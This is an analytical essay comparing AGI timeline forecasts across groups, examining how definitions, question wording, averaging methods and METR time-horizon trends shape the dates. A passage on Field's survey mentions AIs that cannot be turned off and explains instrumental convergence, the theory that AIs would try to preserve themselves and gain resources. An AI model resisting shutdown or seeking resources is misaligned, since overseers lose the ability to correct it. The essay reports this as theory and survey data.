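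Forecasters who have paid more attention to AI tend to give earlier dates. In January 2023, less than three months after the tournament closed, the Samotsvety team put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, while the tournament's superforecasters had put it at 1%. ChatGPT had come out in between, and Samotsvety used a different definition of AGI, a demanding conversation test, but these differences seem too small to explain a thirtyfold gap. In the first half of 2026, Sentinel, a team that also forecasts wars and other global dangers, gave a median date of 2039 for superintelligence, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. LEAP's superforecasters, who did not have to make those assumptions, expected AGI, a less demanding milestone, in 2047.

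Closer study may have led these teams to better forecasts. It may also be that people who already expected AGI soon chose to study it, the same selection effect that makes the safety leaders' dates hard to interpret.

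## How "everything humans can do" moves the date

The groups do not all mean the same thing by AGI. One forecaster might count today's best agents as AGI, while another might require robots that can replace every plumber. These two could agree completely about the technology and still give dates decades apart. Some parts of a definition change the date a lot, while others barely affect it.

### From "figure things out" to every occupation

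Sequoia's "ability to figure things out" is among the easiest definitions to meet, because it requires no particular level of skill or list of tasks. Some people go further and separate generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. If generality alone is enough, AGI has existed for several years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language".

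The term "AGI" has covered a wide range of machines from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's definition was much less demanding. It called for some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including new ones.

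Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) replaces the single threshold with graded levels. It describes AGI as at least as capable as a human at most tasks. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one beats everyone. The levels cover non-physical tasks, and METR notes that the framework classed ChatGPT and Gemini as "emerging AGI". Two people using the framework could therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived simply because they have different levels in mind.

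The ladder distinguishes more levels of skill than of breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the ladder treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. The objection matters for timelines because "most tasks" and "every task" differ in breadth.

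Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. If the value of work is the wages paid for it, a system could fail at 49% of it and still qualify. The charter does not exclude physical work, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a report on an interview with Legg, paraphrases the charter's threshold as most economically valuable *cognitive* labour, which would need no robots. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects equating AGI with economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions.

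The expert panel that gave 2050 had a harder target. Its AGI must beat nine in ten professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is close to DeepMind's "expert" level with "every" in place of "most". A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey describes the milestone slightly differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter about skill and looser about breadth.

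The safety leaders' definition covers more than 90% of all roles, including physical ones. The two milestones in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are the broadest, with one covering every task and the other every occupation.

| Definition, roughly from easiest to hardest | Physical work | Cost limit | What counts as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to figure things out | Not required | None | The system exists |
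| At least as capable as a human at most tasks | Not required | None | The system exists |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Unclear | None | The system exists |
| Expert level in every non-physical occupation | Excluded | Five times human labour | The system is on sale |
| More than 90% of all roles | Included | Cheaper than people | Automation is feasible |
| Every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Automation is feasible |
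| Every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Automation is feasible |

Only part of this order follows from logic. Machines that can do every occupation can also do 90% of roles, so the 90% milestone can't come later. But meeting either the panel's definition or the safety leaders' doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A system that beats experts at every desk job might be unable to lay a brick, and one that can do 95% of roles, including bricklaying, might be a poor tax lawyer. Doing every task should also be at least as hard as doing every occupation, yet forecasters expect machines to reach the occupation milestone much later.

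### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues' own definition is missing from the table because it measures abilities rather than jobs. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Each ability counts for 10% of an AI's total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

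The test items resemble those used to test people. Top marks on two US Advanced Placement physics exams are enough to earn one of the 100 points, and one memory item involves recalling the gist of a story. Physical skills such as motor control don't count.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but nothing for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience after training. In August 2026 the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the much stronger systems released since have no official score.

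According to the paper, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, so the total can hide a crippling weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows that the total depends heavily on how the ten scores are combined. In a plain average, a high score in mathematics can make up for a very low one in memory. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so one very low score drags down the result. Fourati gives GPT-5 58% by the plain average, 16% by the geometric mean and 24% by a measure that averages over a range of such rules. Even the 16% is generous, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, and Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.

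Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. On the published scores, this would raise the plain average from 57% to only 60% but the geometric mean from zero to about 54%, so how large the improvement looks depends on which average is used.

Requiring parity in every ability is stricter than either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail this requirement because their abilities are uneven. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether performing well when prompted is enough. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires "highly autonomous" systems.

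In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will have released a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The 95% threshold is sensible because a system that loses fewer than five points in total must score more than half marks on every ability, which rules out amnesia. A forecast for 100%, the score that the definition equates with AGI, would presumably be later.

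Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties and propose comparing AI on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They argue that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Beating the median person on all ten would be a milestone, and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten would be a much higher one. Researchers can't yet tell whether a system has reached either, because there are large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking).

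### The last task sets the date

If AGI means AI that can do everything people can do, it arrives only when AI masters the last of those abilities. Machines might do nearly all work by 2029 and still not count as AGI because they lack one human ability.

Suppose human work consists of 100 tasks, each with an independent 95% chance of being automated by the end of 2030. The chance that at least 90 are automated by then is about 99%, but the chance that all 100 are is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A forecaster with these beliefs should be almost certain of AGI by the end of 2030 if it means automating at least 90 of the tasks, and almost certain that it won't arrive by then if it means automating all 100.

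The example gives dates if we also assume that the chance of any particular task still being undone halves every three years, from 10% at the end of 2027 to 5% at the end of 2030, 2.5% at the end of 2033, and so on. The chance that at least 90 tasks are done then passes 50% in 2027, but the chance that all 100 are done doesn't pass 50% until 2039, when each task has about a 0.7% chance of being undone. The two dates are twelve years apart, though both follow from the same beliefs about the technology.

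The date for "everything" also depends on how finely someone divides the work. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the date for 90% of them stays in 2027, but the date for all of them moves from 2039 to 2049. A real economy contains far more than 1,000 tasks, and nobody has settled how small a task can be and still count.

The example exaggerates the gap between completing at least 90 tasks and completing all 100, because real tasks are not independent. A model that gets better at planning will probably improve at running a project, arranging a holiday and writing a thesis. If the 100 tasks always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least 90 and the chance of all 100 would both be 95%. A partial link between tasks is more realistic. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes broadly capable by 2030, and that each task has a 99.5% chance of being done if it does and a 77% chance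 if it doesn't. Each task's overall chance is still 95%, but the chance of at least 90 falls from 99% to about 80%, and the chance of all 100 rises from 0.6% to about 48%.

The evidence suggests that AI's abilities are correlated, though far from perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found many abilities to be closely related to the amount of computing power used in training. Seven of their ten scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but those for speed and the two kinds of long-term memory did not change. Broad progress quickly brings AI closer to doing most tasks, but the date when it can do every task depends on the abilities that lag behind.

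The expert panel expects AI to handle long software tasks well before it can do everything humans can. The median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century, is 20 years later. Superforecasters expect the software milestone in 2028 and AGI in 2047, a gap of 19 years. Programming is one of AI's strongest skills, so someone who expects AI to do a full day of it in 2030 can reasonably expect other professions to take longer.

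### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers striking evidence that wording affects forecasts. The researchers surveyed gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

In all three surveys, Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than 60 years between the date for every task and the date for every occupation. The date for every occupation was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. It moved 48 years in little more than a year, so it can't reflect a firm view. The early ends of the forecasts are much closer together, with a 10% chance that AI can do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037.

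Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possibilities. It may be a framing effect, in which different wordings of what is really one question draw different answers. Respondents may also see a weaker link between tasks and occupations than logic suggests. Someone might feel, for example, that a head teacher's job is more than the sum of its tasks.

Another difference is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. A respondent who feared a world war or a ban on AI had a reason to give a later date for occupations, though it would take a high chance of lasting disruption to explain the 69-year gap.

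The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, people dated four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named and dated an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. They could hardly then give an earlier year for all occupations than for that one. No such questions preceded the one about tasks, so people could answer it by picturing very capable machines, without searching for the hardest task. Grace and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could do so by first asking some respondents which task would be automated last, and then asking for a date for all tasks.

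If the explanation is right, 2047 is closer to the researchers' date for *nearly* everything, and 2116 is their date when they take "every" literally. A third method supports the earlier date. The survey also asked people what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation.

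### Robots

Definitions of AGI differ in whether they include physical work, as well as in how many tasks they cover. *Defining AI Agents* explains that in DeepMind's levels, physical ability makes a system more general but is not required. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out of AGI and use "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The safety leaders' threshold of automating over 90% of roles requires robots, because more than a tenth of jobs are held by builders, hairdressers, waiters and others whose work needs something like a human body.

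A robot can be impressive and still unable to replace anyone. One that packed car parts correctly 96% of the time would leave 40 in every 1,000 for someone else to deal with, and packing is only one of the many things factory workers do.

Forecasters do not always expect physical tasks to come last. When Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks in 2023, wiring a house was among those with the latest dates, but so were three tasks that require no physical work: writing a machine learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. If the models that write software can also learn to control robots, progress in intellectual work will bring some progress in physical work, and robots may not lag by decades.

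The safety leader who expected robots to be the limiting factor would have given a date only one to three years earlier for computer work alone. That is one person's guess, and robots also need factories, spare parts and safety approval, none of which improves as fast as software. But if the guess is roughly right, including physical work moves the date much less than changing "90%" to "every".

### Price and availability

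A cost limit matters even less for software. Benaich reports that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, a system that costs five times as much as a person, the most the expert panel's definition allows, would match the person's cost in under eight months. One that costs 100 times as much would do so in under two years. Choosing the safety leaders' stricter "more cheaply" over the panel's limit therefore moves the date by less than a year, as long as prices for long, difficult work fall as fast as prices for test questions. This does not extend to robots, because motors and hands do not get 13 times cheaper every year. The panel's limit applies only to the cost of running the AI.

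Definitions also differ on what has to happen before AGI counts as having arrived. For the individual tasks in the AI Impacts survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. A task could pass this test before any machine had done it. For the expert panel, AGI has to be on sale, and the forecast also depends on when most panellists agree that it exists, which could take months or years longer.

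The gap between machines that could be built and machines that exist is largest for rare jobs. There may never be enough money in piano tuning, for example, for a company to develop a robot that does it. The lack of such a robot could delay AGI indefinitely under a definition that requires working machines for every occupation, but not under one that requires only that they be feasible.

Adoption takes longer still, but none of the main surveys required it. The surveys of safety leaders and published researchers explicitly excluded it, and DeepMind's levels measure potential, not deployment. Adoption can therefore explain differences between these forecasts only if respondents misread the question, which may well happen. Someone who pictures accountants still working in an office in 2040 may answer "not yet", even though a machine could do their work.

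### Early declarations and early dangers

A strict definition makes it harder to announce AGI too soon. When OpenAI announced the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra, there was no agreed test for checking the claim. According to Siegler, Greg Brockman told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contract, so declaring AGI no longer had the legal consequences it once might have. Legg called such declarations premature. He told the Financial Times that it was unclear whether Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, and kept to his long-standing forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

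Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Under a loose definition of AGI, people can argue about such impressions for years. A claim that AI can do every occupation is much easier to refute, because a single occupation it cannot do disproves it.

The case for a loose definition is that AI could have large effects before it is fully general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that can design and produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic, AI that can attack power grids and financial systems, and AI that can carry out all AI research without people. A system that could engineer such a virus but not keep a musical beat would score below 100% on their scale and still be dangerous. A government that waited for machines to master every occupation before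 acting would probably act far too late.

A loose definition has a drawback too, because it carries little information. Employers can't use Sequoia's announcement that AGI is here to work out which jobs an agent can do or how often it will fail. DeepMind's ladder avoids some of the trouble by giving several milestones, each with its own date. For anyone worried about a particular danger, a forecast of the ability that creates it is more useful than either kind of AGI date.

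### Where the definition stops explaining

Differences in definition do not explain the whole disagreement. The expert panel had an easier definition than the safety leaders, one that did not require robots and allowed higher costs, yet its median date is 17 years later.

Someone who attributes the whole disagreement to definitions could reply that the panel had to consider *every* non-physical occupation, while the safety leaders could leave out a tenth of all roles. In the 100-task example, a difference of this kind moved the date by twelve years. But that example assumed the tasks were independent, and correlation between them would shrink the effect.

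Kokotajlo and Lifland offer a closer comparison. Their definition of AGI requires more skill than the panel's and nearly as much breadth, and it also leaves out physical work. In April 2026, the month the panel began answering, their 50% dates were about mid-2029 and mid-2033. The panel's date is 17 to 21 years later, for a machine that is, if anything, less skilled. The panel's AGI must also be on sale and most panellists must agree on it, but these conditions are unlikely to add 17 years. Two forecasters don't represent a whole field, but most of the gap between these two and the panel must come from something other than the definition.

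Definitions explain much more of the disagreement with investors who say AGI is already here. Sequoia, for example, says it is here but does not expect agents to complete a year of expert work until 2034.

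## The groups' answers on one scale

The surveys differ in their definitions and in the form of their answers. Some people named a year, some gave a probability, and some predicted what other forecasters would say. The simplest common scale is the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, since expecting AGI by then means putting that chance at 50% or more.

The table gives this chance wherever the answers allow it. "Rough" marks a figure calculated from the published answers, and a dash marks a missing figure. The row for lab staff comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees that Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI expectations gap*.

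| Group | When | People | What has to arrive | What each person gave | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and investors | November 2025 | Over 300 | A committee's declaration of AGI | One year | – |
| Venture capitalists alone | – | – | – | – | – |
| Leaders of AI companies | 2025–26 | A handful | AGI as each leader describes it | A year or range, in public | At least 50%, if these are 50% dates |
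| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | 1,334 | A Nobel-level discovery, not AGI | Whether AI will be able to make one by 2030 | – |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Ability to automate over 90% of roles | Years for a 25% and a 50% chance | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A few | Top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | Chance before 2028, without a slowdown | At least 35–65% |
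| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 339 members in 2025 | Expert level in every non-physical occupation | Chance before 2100, then years | 2–6% (rough) |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | – | Expert level in every non-physical occupation | Chance before 2100, then years | – |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,714 | Every task | Three pairs of a year and a probability | 16% (rough) |
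| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | – | Every occupation | Three pairs of a year and a probability | 5% (rough) |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 27–32 | Nick Bostrom's agreement that AGI exists | Probability by 2030 | 1% |

Only the company leaders and some members of the AI Futures Project give a probability of at least 50%. The last column still mixes different events, which is hard to avoid in such a table. Lee, for example, put Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027" alongside the expert panel's AGI and the AI Futures Project's automated coder, which should arrive well before AGI.

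### How rough the conversions are

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% times 25%). Spreading that 20% evenly over the 13 years from 2027 to 2039 gives about 6% by the end of 2030. But the experts probably consider AGI less likely to arrive in the next few years than in the late 2030s. A lognormal curve, which starts slowly, gives about 2% if it passes through their 25% and 50% dates.

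If we allow for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the date by which the experts give it a 50% chance moves from 2050 to about 2057. Only one date is available for the superforecasters, 2047, which is not enough to calculate their probability of AGI by 2030.

These calculations multiply the median answers to two separate questions, which may come from different people. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, 50% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes at all, at 5%, 25% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 4%, 12.5% and 57%, with a median of 12.5%. The two methods give the same result if the panellists rank in the same order on both questions. That may be roughly true here, because people who are confident that AGI will come this century probably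 also tend to expect it sooner.

Grace and colleagues' average curve for the published researchers reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between those points gives 16% by 2030. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports another point on the same curve, 20% by 2031, which would make the figure for 2030 about 17% or 18%, close to the straight-line estimate. The curve for every occupation reaches 10% only in 2037, and a straight line from zero in 2023 gives about 5% by 2030.

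Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that this survey may have been biased towards alarm. The article is about extinction risk, but if alarmed researchers were more likely to reply, the 16% is probably too high.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Half of the researchers in the 2023 survey estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated the probability within a given number of years. In the raw medians Adamczewski published for machines doing every task, the first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years and the second gave 30%.

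The difference matters just as much for 2030. The researchers who supplied years gave a 10% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2043, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2030. The others gave 10% by 2033, and a straight line from zero gives about 7% by 2030. The first estimate is about twice the second, although both come from the same survey of one profession.

The effect also appears in answers about a single job. In Adamczewski's analysis of the answers about retail salespeople, the median researcher who supplied probabilities gave automation a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those who supplied years put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier. An unfamiliar definition of AGI can't explain this difference, because the question was about a familiar job.

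One possible reason is that people asked to name a year for a 50% chance have to assume the event will probably happen one day. Some sceptics entered enormous numbers, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 1,310 years. But entering 0% for the next ten years is an easier way to express the same doubt. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects can shift a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

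This helps explain why the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who supplied probabilities, gave such a low figure for 2030. It does not explain the 17-year gap between the safety leaders' 2033 and the expert panel's 2050, because both groups supplied years. The safety leaders' 25% for 2030 is best compared with the 15% from the published researchers who also supplied years. The difference is about ten percentage points, although the researchers answered more than two years earlier.

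The form of a question can matter most when the probability is tiny. In work on human extinction published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Someone who thinks in whole percentages may write 1% for something they consider almost impossible, so the tournament's 1% could stand for a much smaller chance.

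### Fitting and averaging the answers

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each researcher's answers. Such a curve can pass exactly through two of a person's three points but usually not all three. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%.

The group's combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski refitted the answers with flexible curves that pass through all three points.

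The method of combining people's estimates matters much more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski took the median. The mean is higher than the median in the early years, because a minority who are confident that machines will soon do everything pull it up, and lower in later years, because a minority of firm doubters pull it down. The figures for the safety leaders and the expert panel are medians, so the published researchers look somewhat more optimistic about 2030 in the table than they would if their figure were also a median.

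The mean also changes little when sceptical forecasters become much more sceptical. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean on this survey because many respondents' probabilities for a given year were effectively 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can pull the whole result to that extreme.

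He also merged the questions about every task and every occupation because he considered them almost the same. Using medians and the flexible curves, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original curve for the question about every task reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. A straight line from zero in 2023 to his 20% in 2048 gives about 6% for 2030, close to the expert panel's figure.

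The merged estimate of 2073 is a useful check on the well-known 2047 estimate, but it should not replace it. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that the median is one. The answers he merged also vary so widely that 2073 may not match many researchers' own views. Only half of the individual forecasts for 2048 fell between 1% and 60%. He recommends quoting two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than a single year.

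People who cite the survey usually choose the earlier of its two dates, which is for every task rather than every occupation. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for every task, and one gave both. Sarma and colleagues also give both, but they mistakenly say that the later one requires "economic deployment" as well. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones.

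### Predicting what the panel will say

The expert panel's 2025 question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 led to a dispute about what the answers meant. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and their average predictions were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. The institute reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

In November 2025 a reader objected to this, pointing out that forecasting 55% of the vote for a candidate does not mean giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

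One of the researchers defended the design, arguing that no objective test can settle which description fits best, but the institute can score forecasts of colleagues' judgement and reward accurate ones. The institute accepted, however, that it had described the results badly. By 2 December it had changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

The probability of rapid progress and the expected share of votes for it are sometimes equal. If a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects everyone to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to do so otherwise, the expected share is also 23%. But suppose the panellist thinks that a fifth of the panel would choose "rapid" even after moderate progress. An answer of 23% then implies a probability of only about 4%, because most of the expected votes come from panellists who would call moderate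 progress "rapid".

The reader also complained that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. The researcher replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If so, we can learn little from the 28% about how likely the panel thinks progress is to stall.

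The panel's later question about AGI avoids the main problem because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree AGI exists, not the size of that majority.

### The same questions for different groups

When groups answer identical questions, the definition and question format can't explain a gap between them. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. Sacher and colleagues report that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differences in expectations of AI progress by 2030"). They disagreed mainly about how fast it will improve.

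The 91% is a share of people, not a probability. A system could also make such a discovery without being able to do most jobs.

Sacher and colleagues' results on people's own jobs are closer to the usual definitions of AGI. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. The two groups' answers are not fully comparable, because a programmer and a nurse who answer this question are judging different work.

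Groups of experts also disagree when they answer the same question. More than a decade ago, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups how soon human-level AI, once it existed, would lead to machines far better than people at most professions. Their results appear in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). People from conferences on AGI gave a median chance of 90% that this would happen within 30 years of human-level AI, while the most cited AI researchers gave 50%.

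*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the survey that best matches the groups compared here. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. About two-thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work.

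Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This requires great skill but less breadth than most definitions, since the system need not do any other job. Field asked when people *should* build it, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", and reports no forecast of when they will. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while 36% of the industry group preferred rapid development. Safety researchers tend to want AGI later than engineers do, although in other surveys they expect it sooner than most researchers.

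The closest measure to a forecast is how strongly people agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Safety researchers averaged 1.86, academics 3.18 and people in industry 2.93. The answers reflect worry as well as timing, because someone who expects AGI in 2060 may still think it worth worrying about now. The industry group's answers were much closer to the academics' than to the safety researchers', both here and when Field asked whether existing methods can produce AGI. These engineers do not seem to share the confidence of the people who run AI companies, although the group was small.

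The groups were furthest apart on whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers also strongly rejected the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, averaging 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. Field found that people who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to know less about the ideas used in safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different goals would all try to preserve themselves and gain resources.

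Field suggests that this unfamiliarity may cause some of the scepticism. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Existing worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, three of which warned about technology, and their opinions changed very little.

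No public survey seems to have asked venture capitalists and any of the other groups the same AGI question. 80,000 Hours also had to use separate sources to compare its five kinds of expert. Until someone surveys venture capitalists alongside another group, their row will stay empty, and nobody can say whether they expect AGI sooner than the engineers they fund.

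## Whether current methods will get there: the technical disagreement

Two forecasters can agree on what AGI means, answer the same question and still give dates twenty years apart because they disagree about the technology. Some think today's methods, with more computing power and more training, will produce every ability AGI needs. Others think at least one ability is missing and nobody yet knows how to supply it. Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development and whether companies will have the chips, money and permission to continue at the present rate.

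### How METR measures progress

The best-known evidence that current methods are working is a graph of METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

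p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

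METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon in 2023 at about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's in late 2025 at five hours and 20 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The growth rate depends on the period measured. The table shows four estimates and extends each one from 40 hours in November 2026 to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work.

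| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | November 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | November 2028 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | July 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | April 2028 |

Even the slowest trend in METR's data reaches year-long software tasks before the end of 2030. Someone who accepts the measure and still expects AGI in 2050 must therefore think that the trend won't continue, or that success at such tasks would leave much of human work undone.

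### How solid the trend is

The latest values are much less certain than the growth rate. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them, and the times for the rest were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. METR later warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, using a new set that includes much longer tasks.

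*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human task times would affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

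Fithian's statistical study *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was in the easier range, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may be an illusion. But this does not explain the recent pace, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, was already past that range. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon 2.4 doublings longer, or one doubling every 3.7 months.

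### Test tasks and real work

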